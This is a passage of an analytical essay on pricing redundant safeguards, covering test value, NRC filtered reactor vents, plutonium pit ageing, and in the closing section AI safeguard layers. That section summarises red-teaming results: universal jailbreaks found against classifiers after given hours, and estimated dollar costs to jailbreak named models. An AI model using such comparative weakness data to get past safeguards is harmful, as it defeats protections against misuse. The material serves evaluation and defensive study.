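The $225,000 comes from the two cases where the copy is the wrong purchase. If the owner learned that p is 0.1, they would switch to the assured safeguard and save $1.41 million, which at a 10% probability is worth $141,000. If they learned that p is 0.001, they would buy nothing and save $210,000, which at a 40% probability is worth $84,000. The total equals the copy's average regret, because regret measures what the owner loses by not knowing p.

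Information is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. If the assured safeguard were priced above $2.01 million a year, it would cost more in total than the copy even with p at 0.1, so learning that p was 0.1 would be worth nothing to this owner.

### What a fifty-trial test is worth

Real tests leave some doubt about p. To price a test before running it, the owner lists the possible results, updates the belief about p for each, finds the cost of the cheapest option under that belief, and averages these costs over the results. The table shows this calculation for fifty trials of the existing safeguard, with costs in thousands of dollars a year.

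| Failures in 50 trials | Chance of this result | Expected cost of the second copy | Cost of the assured safeguard | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 367 | 700 | Second copy |
| 1 | 18.1% | 523 | 700 | Second copy |
| 2 | 8.2% | 734 | 700 | Assured |
| 3 or more | 13.1% | 1,640 | 700 | Assured |

Keeping the single safeguard is never the cheapest choice here. Even after fifty clean trials it would cost $587,000 a year. The owner's best plan is therefore to buy assurance if two or more trials fail, and the copy otherwise. The expected cost of this plan is

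0.606 × 367 + 0.181 × 523 + 0.213 × 700 = 466,

so the test is worth 592 − 466 = 126, or about $126,000 a year for as long as the purchase lasts. Over ten years, without discounting, that is $1.26 million, or about $25,000 per trial.

Nearly all of this value comes from catching the worst case, p = 0.1, in which at least two trials fail 97% of the time. If p is 0.01, the test gives a false alarm 9% of the time, and the owner then overpays by $292,000 a year. If p is 0.03, two or more trials fail nearly half the time, but the mistake costs only $27,000 a year.

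Each additional trial adds less value. A single trial is worth about $13,000 a year, ten are worth $80,000 and two hundred about $184,000. Part of the gain from ten to two hundred arises because two hundred clean trials, unlike ten, can make the owner confident enough in the single safeguard to buy nothing.

These prices are valid only if trials resemble real demands, which the owner can't be sure of. They also exclude the cost of waiting. If the plant runs on its single safeguard during the test, the expected cost is $1.94 million a year instead of $592,000, so each month of delay costs about $112,000. An eleven-month delay would cancel the test's entire ten-year value. If the supplier will lease the copy or take it back, the owner can avoid the cost of delay by installing the copy at once and testing it while it runs.

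### Filters for reactor vents

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, faced a similar choice after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan. At 31 American reactors with two older containment designs, Mark I and Mark II, operators may need to vent steam and gas in an accident to keep the containment from bursting. The Fukushima operators had been unable to work their vents properly, and the built-up pressure hampered their efforts to cool the fuel. In March 2012 the NRC ordered more reliable vents at all 31 reactors.

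The main purpose of that order was to prevent fuel from melting. If the fuel had already melted, the vents might fail in the heat and radiation, and if they worked they would release radioactive material. The NRC's staff therefore considered vents strong enough to survive a meltdown, and the same vents with filters. A third alternative, the confinement strategy, would set a performance standard and let each plant decide how to meet it. In Ehrlich and Becker's terms, the reliable vents were self-protection against a meltdown, while a filter would be self-insurance.

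The staff valued each benefit by multiplying the yearly harm prevented by its price and by a factor that adds up future years:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r,

where r is the discount rate of 3% and T is the 25 years left on an average license. The factor is 17.6. The staff estimated that a filtered vent would prevent 8.2 rem of public radiation dose per reactor per year, averaged over the small chance of an accident. At $2,000 per rem, this is worth about $290,000 per reactor. NRC's *Evaluation of Options* adds $600,000 for property away from the site, $430,000 for property on it and $19,000 for workers' doses. The total of about $1.3 million compares with a cost of $16.1 million.

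The fleet-wide figures in NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements* lead to the same result. They are in millions of 2012 dollars.

| Option | Cost | Benefit, low case | Benefit, best estimate | Benefit, high case | Shortfall, best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vents, Mark I | 72–95 | about 0.1 | 18–22 | 66–83 | 50–77 |
| Stronger vents, Mark II | 52–110 | under 0.1 | 6–8 | 24–29 | 45–100 |
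| Filtered vents, all 31 reactors | 520–670 | 0.7–36 | 42–87 | 160–230 | 430–630 |
| Confinement strategy | 180–260, plus unpriced costs | 0.5–25 | 45–71 | 140–200 | 110–220 |

Even in the high case, the priced benefits of filters fell short of their cost by at least $290 million. The staff still recommended filters because it highly valued benefits it had not priced, including easier emergency planning and less contaminated land. It gave particular weight to defence in depth, the principle that several barriers should stand between the fuel and the public.

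The concern about barriers was reasonable, because in an earlier NRC study a Mark I containment had roughly a 75% chance of failing once the fuel was damaged. The overall risk of a large release was still similar to that of other designs, because these reactors have many ways to pump water into the core. But a long power cut disables many of the pumps at once, as happened at Fukushima. The filter was partly a hedge against this common cause of failure.

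### The implied price of defence in depth

The staff ranked each alternative as highest, middle or lowest on eleven unpriced factors, but a ranking can't show whether the factors together are worth $50 million or $5 billion. Given the shortfall, the unpriced benefits had to be worth at least $430 million to $630 million for filters to be worthwhile, or $14 million to $20 million per reactor. That is five to fifteen times the benefits the staff had priced.

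The figure is easier to judge per accident. The staff's best estimate was one relevant accident per reactor every 50,000 years, so the per-reactor figures imply priced benefits of about $3.8 billion per accident. A filter would have to prevent about $46 billion of harm per accident to cover its cost, so the unpriced benefits would have to be worth about $42 billion.

Uncertainty about the frequency of accidents does not close this gap. When the staff repeated the calculation with accidents ten times as frequent, the filtered vent still lost $2.7 million per reactor. On the staff's figures, it would break even at about twelve times the best estimate, or one accident in roughly 4,200 reactor-years. A stronger vent without a filter cost about $2 million per reactor and would break even at 2.6 times the best estimate. An 18% chance that accidents were ten times as frequent would have been enough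 to justify it. With the higher fleet-wide costs for Mark I reactors, that chance would have to be 25 to 48%.

The filter should be compared with the stronger vent, since a plant could buy the vent alone. Adding the filter raised the cost by $14.1 million per reactor and the priced benefits by $0.56 million, or about four cents of benefit per dollar spent. When the staff assumed both the higher accident frequency and $4,000 per rem, the filtered vent finally passed, with a net benefit of $0.35 million, but the vent without a filter was ahead by $7.4 million.

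Uncertainty about the size of the loss could matter more. In one of the staff's simulations, the containment burst and offsite property damage came to $850 million. A deliberately pessimistic one put the economic loss at $33 billion. *Federal Nuclear Regulator Opts Not To Reconsider Critical Safety Enhancements*, a press release from Beyond Nuclear (2014), which campaigns against nuclear power, reports that a National Research Council committee put the cost of a Fukushima-style accident at one American plant above $200 billion, compared with the NRC's estimate of $6 billion. If the committee was right, a filter that prevented a quarter of the damage would pay for itself at the accident frequency the staff used.

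The staff's recommendation was therefore defensible only to someone who believed that its model missed over nine tenths of the harm a filter would prevent. Critics could have checked that belief if the staff had priced more of the harm. The staff also listed uncertainty as an unpriced benefit, although much of it concerned accident frequencies and losses that an expected-cost calculation can average over. Counting it again under defence in depth risks valuing the same hedge twice. The filter's cost was also uncertain. Some outside parties expected it to be $30 million to $45 million per reactor, which would raise the break-even harm to between $88 billion and $131 billion per accident.

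### What the Commission decided

In March 2013, the five commissioners who head the NRC ordered the stronger vents but not the filters. According to Beyond Nuclear's *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, the vote against ordering filters was 4 to 1, with the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, in favor. One of the four who voted against was George Apostolakis, whose early work on common-mode failures covers the same problem of barriers that fail together.

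The NRC did not say in its announcement whether defence in depth was worth $630 million. The commissioners gave the staff a year to complete a technical evaluation, gather more public comment, and compare filters with ways of using existing equipment to reduce releases by a similar amount. A rule on filtering was to follow by March 2017. Kearney (2012), in *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents*, reported that the industry and the NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety had preferred a flexible standard of this kind. The staff had objected that it would take too long.

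The industry also argued, according to Power Magazine, that if molten fuel falls to the containment floor and nobody cools it with water, radioactive material will escape in many places and bypass the vent and its filter. If so, a filter without a water supply to cool the fuel would fail as a backup in some of the accidents the owner bought it for.

The commissioners had in effect bought the cheaper vents at once and paid for a study before deciding on the more expensive filters. By the staff's best estimates, waiting cost little. Each year without filters added about $1 million in expected accident losses across the 31 reactors, while the filters would have added about $437 million to the cost of the vents. Even if the filters' benefit had been large enough to cover their cost, a year's delay would have cost about $25 million.

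The study led the staff to drop its recommendation for filters and propose a rule on vents and water instead. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a long power cut was less likely to damage the fuel than the staff had estimated in 2012. Satorius added that water from outside would protect the containment in a wide range of accidents, even without a filter, and that the industry already planned to provide that water. In August 2015 the commissioners told the staff to stop work on the rule, according to Kearney (2017), in *Hardened Vents and Filtration*. Senator Edward Markey criticised them for voting 3 to 1 against even seeking public comment on filters, in a statement reposted by TMIA as *Markey* (2015).

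The study did not settle how much an accident would cost. Satorius reported that filters would further reduce land contamination and economic damage, but the staff rejected them because they failed a test based on individuals' risk of death. That risk was already below the NRC's safety goal, and the risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the limit. The test did not count a filter's main benefit, which is to keep land usable after people have left it.

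## Safeguards that wear out at an unknown rate

The NRC lost little by waiting for the filter study, because its staff estimated that an accident was equally likely each year. An owner loses more by waiting when the existing safeguard is getting worse. The owner then has to decide when to replace it as well as which product to use, and the better product may not be available for years.

### Falling, constant and rising failure rates

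Engineers often describe ageing with the Weibull model. It gives the yearly failure rate among units that have survived to age t as

h(t) = (k/η) × (t/η)^(k−1),

where η sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is below 1, the rate falls with age, as happens when units with manufacturing flaws break early and leave the sound ones behind. If k is exactly 1, the rate is constant and a working old unit is as good as a new one. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for parts that corrode or crack. Whatever the value of k, 63% of units fail by age η. The table shows three shapes for an η of 20 years.

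| k | Yearly failure rate at age 1 | At age 10 | At age 30 | Age by which 10% have failed | Age by which 90% have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.2 years | 106 years |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.1 years | 46 years |
| 4 | 0.000025 | 0.025 | 0.68 | 11.4 years | 24.6 years |

If the owner tests a safeguard at regular intervals, p rises in proportion to this rate. When k is 4, p rises eightfold each time the safeguard's age doubles.

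A clean record means much less if k may be high, because the failure rate could still rise steeply after the record ends. Suppose 100 units have each run for ten years without a failure. If the rate is constant, the owner can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of them will fail in the next ten years. If k is 4, that limit rises to 36%.

### Copies of the same age

A high k also bunches failures together. If k is 10 and η is 20 years, four fifths of the units fail between the ages of 16 and 22. An owner who installed every copy in the same year could lose most of them within a few years, even if no single event damages them all.

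Staggering the ages of two copies makes them less likely to fail together. Suppose each copy's chance of failing on a demand, p, rises steadily from zero to 0.02 over ten years, after which the owner replaces it. If both copies are the same age, the average chance that both fail on a demand is 0.000133. If one is five years older than the other, it is 0.000083, or 38% lower. To stagger them, the owner only has to replace one copy early, once.

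Staggering replacements helps less when η is uncertain. If the owner expected the make to last twenty years and it wears out in eight, both copies will be unreliable well before their replacement dates.

### The latest date to order

The owner of the hypothetical plant has a pair of copies and could replace them with the assured safeguard, which becomes the better buy once p passes about 0.032. The assured safeguard takes time to arrive, so

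latest order date = date at which the assured option becomes the better buy − lead time.

If p starts at p₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches a change point p* after

ln(p*/p₀) / ln(1 + g) years.

The table applies this to a p that starts at 0.01, with a lead time of three years. It also shows how much more it would cost to order today, or a year from today, than to have the assured safeguard arrive on exactly the right date. Like the plant's other figures, these are illustrative. They assume that the owner starts paying for the assured safeguard on delivery and then stops paying for the second copy.

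| Yearly growth in p | Years until p reaches 0.032 | Latest order date | Extra cost of ordering today | Extra cost of ordering in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.2 | In about 2 years | $210,000 | $67,000 |
| 50% | 2.9 | About 2 months ago | $2,000 | $160,000 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 1.3 years ago | $478,000 | $2,354,000 |

An owner who knew p was growing by 25% a year could wait about two years. In the other two cases the owner is already late, though at 50% the delay costs almost nothing.

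Having the assured safeguard too early costs at most $400,000 a year, the difference between its total cost and the price of the second copy, whereas the cost of having it too late grows with p and has no such limit. If the owner thinks p is growing by either 25% or 100% a year, ordering today is better than ordering in a year if the chance of the faster growth is above about 7%.

Counting failures is a slow way to find out which growth rate is right. After a year, p would be 0.0125 at the slowest rate and 0.02 at the fastest, and it takes about 3,000 trials to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Measuring the wear itself, such as the depth of corrosion on a valve seat, is usually quicker if engineers know how wear affects p.

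### Keeping the ability to build

The owner could also pay the supplier to shorten the lead time. Suppose that keeping a production line ready lets the supplier deliver the assured safeguard in one year instead of three. The owner could then wait eight months before ordering, even in the fastest case.

If the three growth rates are equally likely, the best plan without this arrangement is to order today, at an average extra cost of $230,000. With the arrangement, an owner who learns the growth rate within eight months can order for the right date and avoid all of that cost, so the arrangement is worth up to $230,000. Economists call this option value, the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. There is no option value if the owner will learn nothing new before the deadline.

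### How plutonium pits age

The United States faces this problem with plutonium pits, the hollow shells at the core of its nuclear weapons. Explosives around a pit crush it to start the nuclear explosion. Pits are safeguards only in the loose sense that the government keeps the weapons to deter attack. The government doesn't know how fast the existing pits are wearing out, but it has to decide when to pay for a factory that can replace them.

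Plutonium damages itself as it decays. Marvin Adams, then a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, told Physics Today that over about fifty years every atom gets knocked out of its place in the metal at least once (*Despite unknowns, NNSA plunges ahead on plutonium pits*, 2023). The decay also leaves tiny helium bubbles in the metal. Some of the damage repairs itself as atoms settle back into place.

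In 2003 the usual estimate of a pit's life was 45 to 60 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon “Pit” Production Options for Congress*. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that most types would last more than 100 years. Physics Today gives the study's range as at least 85 to 100 years, with no need to replace the oldest pits before 2063. It also reports that several directors of Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that design the weapons' nuclear parts, have called the classified version less reassuring.

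In 2012 the other laboratory, Livermore, reported no unexpected ageing in plutonium with the equivalent of about 150 years of damage. Researchers can speed up the damage by mixing in a short-lived isotope. A mixture with 7.5% plutonium-238 accumulates sixteen years of damage in one year, according to *Dealing with a debacle*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by critics of the current production plan. But Livermore aged samples of plutonium rather than whole pits, which also have an outer shell and welds that can corrode. Los Alamos cautioned in 2013 that researchers had never carried out some of the planned studies.

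JASON returned to the subject in a short 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. JASON saw no impending problem but warned that the computer models might be unreliable for older pits and that the laboratories had not given the research enough priority. It gave no new estimate of pit lifetime and urged the government to restart production "as expeditiously as possible".

The latest assessment, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), finds that the plutonium is ageing slowly and that the changes don't call present performance into question. The public summary again gives no lifetime in years. It says updated assessments for each type of weapon are expected by fiscal year 2030. It also recommends establishing production because it may be needed if problems appear.

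The summary also corrects the claim in the critics' Bulletin article that ageing is imperceptible for more than 150 years. JASON reports that since 2010 researchers have begun to see some effects in plutonium as old as that in the stockpile. The critics' broader point, that ageing is slow, is still consistent with every JASON study.

Pits that have aged slowly so far could still have very different lifetimes. JASON defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing has used up too much of the weapon's performance margin, its distance from failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a pit has lost a tenth of its margin in 40 years. If it loses the same amount every year, the margin lasts 400 years. If the loss grows with the square of age, the margin lasts 126 years, and if it grows with the cube, 86 years. The physics of ageing therefore matters more than the clean record. JASON also warns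 that statistical analyses of historical data not collected for this purpose are risky.

### How many pits a year

The lifetime determines how fast a factory has to work:

required yearly production = number of pits ÷ years left after production starts.

The simplest version assumes 3,700 pits, all from 1980, and production from 2032. The pit count is close to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' figure of 3,750 operational warheads for September 2020. The two dates are less accurate. *Nuclear Weapons* (Dodge 2021), a Heritage Foundation paper in favor of new production, dates most of the pits to between 1978 and 1989. NNSA first expected to finish the larger of its two planned factories between 2032 and 2035, so the model uses the earliest year.

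If the factories replace the oldest pits first and the pits' ages are evenly spread, the deadline that matters is the one for the youngest pits, made in 1989. The table's last two columns use that deadline.

| Pit lifetime | All pits from 1980, start in 2032 | Oldest first, start in 2032 | Oldest first, start in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 years | 112 a year | 88 a year | 95 a year |
| 100 years | 77 a year | 65 a year | 69 a year |
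| 150 years | 38 a year | 35 a year | 36 a year |

The two corrections partly cancel out, and neither matters nearly as much as the pits' lifetime. Congress has required a capacity of 80 pits a year, which is enough if pits last 100 years, too little if they last 85, and more than double what is needed if they last 150. The real requirement is a little higher than the table shows, because inspectors cut up some pits each year to examine them.

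The number of pits to replace is also partly a choice. About 1,800 of the 3,750 warheads were deployed, and the rest were in reserve. If pits last 100 years, replacing only those in deployed warheads, starting in 2035, would take 33 pits a year.

### What the factories cost and when they may open

NNSA plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the cost estimate for Savannah River rose from $3.6 billion in 2017 for a factory making 80 pits a year to as much as $11.1 billion for one making 50. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (February 2026), an audit for Congress, later put the possible cost at over $22 billion.

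In May 2026 NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, told senators that $20 billion was "not an acceptable number" and that the agency was rebidding the site's contract (Salem, *NNSA's Williams expresses disappointment in SRPPF*, 2026). Five months later the agency set an official baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026). The approval also allowed full construction to begin (Defense Daily, *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*). A training centre costs another $1.4 billion, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organisation.

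The plutonium program at Los Alamos is expensive too. Mello (2026), who heads the Study Group, calculates that it will cost a total of $5.2 billion through 2026 and $13.5 billion through 2031. GAO's recommendation that NNSA estimate the life-cycle cost of pit production is still open.

The auditors reported a completion date of September 2035 for Savannah River and said it might slip. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA now gives a range of late 2031 to mid-2035, but that some of its employees doubt the schedule. Los Alamos is supposed to reach 30 pits a year by December 2028, but it has never made more than 11 in a year for the stockpile.

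Research into ageing is also late. GAO found that part of a new underground facility for testing plutonium without a nuclear explosion would cost 22% more than planned and open about three years late. JASON wants experiments there before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. The assessments due by 2030 may therefore lack some of the best evidence.

### Ordering the second factory now or in 2030

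The ordering rule shows the consequence of waiting for those assessments. Savannah River's lead time is about 17 years, from the plan's adoption in 2018 to completion in 2035. That is typical, since a 2019 study found that no successful major NNSA project above $700 million had taken less than 16 years.

Suppose Los Alamos makes 30 pits a year from the start of 2029. A second factory could open in 2036 if NNSA continues the project now, or in 2047 if it stops and orders the factory again in 2030. The table shows how many pits the second factory would have to make each year to replace all 3,700 in time.

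| Pit lifetime | Second factory opens in 2036 | Second factory opens in 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 years | 62 a year | 87 a year |
| 100 years | 36 a year | 45 a year |
| 150 years | 4 a year | 4 a year |

For a factory making 50 pits a year, waiting changes the result from success to failure only if pits last between about 91 and 98 years. If they last longer, say 100 years, the factory is large enough on either date. With a shorter lifetime, such as 85 years, both plans fall short, the later one by more.

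At the 3% discount rate that the NRC's staff used for reactor vents, delaying $23.5 billion of spending for four years is worth about $2.6 billion, if the price doesn't rise. If there is also a 10% chance that the assessments show the factory to be unnecessary, waiting saves an expected $2.1 billion more. The government has to weigh these savings against the chance of a pit shortage multiplied by its cost, but nobody has published a figure for either. Some of the $23.5 billion may also be impossible to save, because contractors have already started work.

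The case for waiting depends on how many pits Los Alamos can make. If pits last 100 years and Los Alamos makes 30 a year, a factory that makes 50 a year can be ordered as late as 2034. If Los Alamos makes only 20, the factory had to be ordered by 2022. This is a problem for the critics' plan in the Bulletin article, which would pause Savannah River and have Los Alamos show that it can reliably make 10 to 20 pits a year. If Los Alamos makes 20 a year, a second factory that opened in 2047 would have to make about 60 a year if pits last 100 years, and 104 if they last 85.

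Still, the small line has option value. The critics argue that a working line would give the government a base for building more, which would shorten the time between a decision and the first new pits. If the small line cut the lead time for a second factory from 17 years to ten, a factory ordered in 2030 would enter service in 2040 instead of 2047. Adams's agency hasn't shown that it can make pits reliably at any scale, so learning to do so probably shortens the lead time more than pouring concrete at a second site.

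Supporters of using two sites reply that a single site can fail and a second would be a backup. Los Alamos, for example, stopped its main plutonium operations for more than three years after safety violations in 2013. But the two sites would share causes of failure. NNSA trains workers for both at Los Alamos, and both depend on the few American companies that make glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle plutonium.

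### Reserves and reused pits

The government also has about 15,000 pits from dismantled warheads in storage in Texas, roughly four for every warhead in the stockpile. They are a good backup against a fault in one design, such as a bad weld, but a poor one against the ageing of plutonium, because they are at least as old as the pits they would replace. JASON's 2019 letter notes that reusing pits can solve some problems but does not make the plutonium any younger.

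Reusing stored pits has other limits. NNSA wants its new warheads to have insensitive explosives, which are less likely to go off in an accident, and these need pits of a different shape. Adams told Physics Today that no stored pits of that kind suit the new designs. A reused pit would also be at least 40 years old when it entered a new warhead and would then have to last several more decades.

One cheaper way to gain time is to add more of the tritium gas that the weapons inject into the pit to boost the explosion, which widens the performance margin. Adams agrees that this works but says it can be done only once, and NNSA's copy of the 2019 letter states that the laboratories had already done it or were doing it. The letter also recommends keeping weapons of different types and ages as a hedge against common-mode failures from ageing, the same remedy as staggering two copies of a valve.

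Dodge makes the strongest argument from common age. Most of the pits come from one factory over about eleven years, so they may wear out at roughly the same time, and the damage may speed up with age. The United States could then lose much of its arsenal before it could replace the pits. The danger is real in principle, but a factory making 80 pits a year would do little against it, because replacing all 3,700 would take 46 years. Replacing them within ten years would take nearly five times the capacity. If only one type were faulty, such as the 540 or so W87 missile warheads, making 80 pits a year would replace them in about seven years, and making 20 a year would take 27. The planned factories are therefore useful mainly against gradual ageing or a fault in a single type.

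### New warheads as the reason for new pits

Critics also dispute that ageing is the reason for the program. Spaulding (2025), in *Plutonium Pit Production*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the demand for new pits comes from new warhead designs. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse NNSA of hurrying to fix a problem that scientists say doesn't exist.

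The production schedule supports the narrower claim. The first 800 or so pits, about ten years of output from both factories, are for the W87-1, a new warhead for land-based missiles. There are already enough W87s to put one on each of the 400 missiles, so the critics infer that the new warheads are meant to let each missile carry three. NNSA then plans to replace all 1,900 submarine missile warheads with new ones. At 80 pits a year, the two programs together would take about 34 years.

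A new pit in a new design replaces an old pit only if an old warhead retires each time a new one enters service. The W87-1 is officially a replacement for the W78, an older type. But if the 800 warheads are added to the stockpile, the number of ageing pits stays the same and the factories start replacing them ten years later. Moving the effective start to 2045 raises the required rate for an 85-year lifetime from 95 pits a year to 128.

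The broader claim goes beyond the evidence. Spaulding and Asplund write that JASON's 2026 study doesn't support a requirement for 80 pits a year. JASON's public summary gives no production rate, so it supports neither 80 nor a lower number, though JASON does recommend building the capability. Dodge openly gives reasons other than ageing, including the growth of China's arsenal and the need to expand production in a crisis.

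Those reasons may justify a factory, but they need to be priced separately. If ageing is the only reason, the required capacity is between 36 and 95 pits a year from 2035, and the assessments due by 2030 could narrow that range. If the aim is to put more warheads on each missile, the number of pits needed can't be determined by plutonium research, so waiting for that research has no option value.

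## What AI safeguards cost, how often they fail and how far they overlap

Nobody can count the failures of an ageing pit, because the government doesn't detonate its weapons to test them. The developer of an AI system, by contrast, can test a safeguard thousands of times a day and measure its failure probability, p, on the test requests. But in real use, many requests come from people searching for one that the safeguard will miss, and whoever finds one can use it again. Published failure rates therefore need some interpretation before they can be used to set a price.

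### Five layers and their costs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually have several layers of protection. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, which are programs that block requests and answers that look harmful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this reasoning for signs of trouble. Containment limits what a model can reach, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Human reviewers look at cases that the other layers flag.

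| Layer | Demand | Failure | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A harmful request reaches the model | The model gives a useful answer | Training, harmless requests refused |
| Classifiers | A harmful request or answer passes through | The classifier lets it pass | Computing, harmless requests refused |
| Reasoning monitor | The model reasons towards a harmful act | The monitor raises no alarm | Computing, delay, false alarms |
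| Containment | The model tries to reach something off limits | The attempt succeeds | Slower work, tools the model can't use |
| Human review | A harmful case reaches a reviewer | The reviewer clears it | Staff, delay |

A layer's price should include only the extra cost of adding it. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the usual form of refusal training also makes a model more helpful, so developers would pay for much of it anyway.

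Failures also differ in severity. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as well for detail as an unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak can also make the model less capable; two of them cut one model's score on a hard science exam from 74% to 49% and 32% respectively. A buyer who assumes that every failure causes the full loss will therefore pay too much for the next layer of safeguards.

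### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed figures on its safeguards. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote rules about what to allow, used Claude to generate examples from them, and trained the classifiers on those examples.

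It then sent 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts to a model with and without the classifiers. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without them and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that got past refusal training (4.4 ÷ 86). The set included many of the most effective known attacks, so the 86% is not p for an ordinary harmful request.

The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, although this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

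The 2026 version is much cheaper because it works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reads numbers the model already computes while it writes. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together. The cost is

computing cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage.

In an earlier design, the first stage was a small classifier that cost a third as much to run as the larger second-stage classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. The design therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on all traffic. The probe that replaced the small classifier costs almost nothing to run and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055. That is an eighth of the earlier design's cost and matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The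 table compares the four designs they tested.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Found per million attempts | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
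| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is a jailbreak that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

The evidence for the lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for fewer failures. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests.

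Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about a third.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing, handles a million harmless requests a day and loses $1 for each one it wrongly refuses. The 2025 classifiers would cost $23.7 million a year in computing and $1.4 million in refusals. Anthropic estimates that the new ones add about 1% to computing for one of its larger models, so they would cost $1 million in computing and $0.2 million in refusals. Suppose also that either version stops 95% of the attacks that get past refusal training, and that each successful attack causes $1 billion of harm. The older classifiers would break even if one attack got past refusal training every 38 years, and the newer ones if one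 did so about every 800 years.

### Why the second stage is not a backup

The larger classifier sees only what the probe escalates, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the classifier misses 2% of the rest, the system misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. If either stage could block an exchange by itself and they failed independently, the system would miss 0.02%.

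The second stage is meant to prevent false alarms, like the rule that two out of three gas detectors must agree. Cunningham and colleagues keep misses low by letting the probe escalate freely, and it sends the second stage about 110 exchanges for each one the system finally refuses. The whole classifier system is a backup to refusal training, and the buyer should price it as one layer.

### Failure rates measured in hours and dollars

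The figure of five vulnerabilities per million attempts measures how rarely testers got past the safeguard. It is not a failure probability in the sense used for a relief valve, because after one tester has succeeded, the same approach may work on most later requests, and for that person p rises from almost zero to nearly one. The effort needed for the first success is a better measure.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break its first classifiers. About 339 people with some success in the challenge spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but on the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across most harmful requests of a given kind. The company paid the four $55,000 in total. Participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they were succeeding,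 which a real attacker would lack, and the company did not repair the classifiers during the test.

Cunningham and colleagues report that in later tests of a similar pair of classifiers, testers found four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours each on average. Testers found only one against the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the testing program found one against the probe-based system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the program had found one against the preceding two-stage design either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

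The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, from another released six months later. Protection was often much weaker for other kinds of misuse, because some classifiers cover only one subject. More capable models were not reliably safer, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

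The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would spend, in dollars, to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

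These figures are for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's tools. An expert could find more ways past the safeguards, and the nonprofit warns that a high figure doesn't certify a model as secure.

To use such figures in a price, the owner has to change the expected-loss rule:

expected yearly loss = would-be attackers per year × share willing and able to pay the cost × loss per success.

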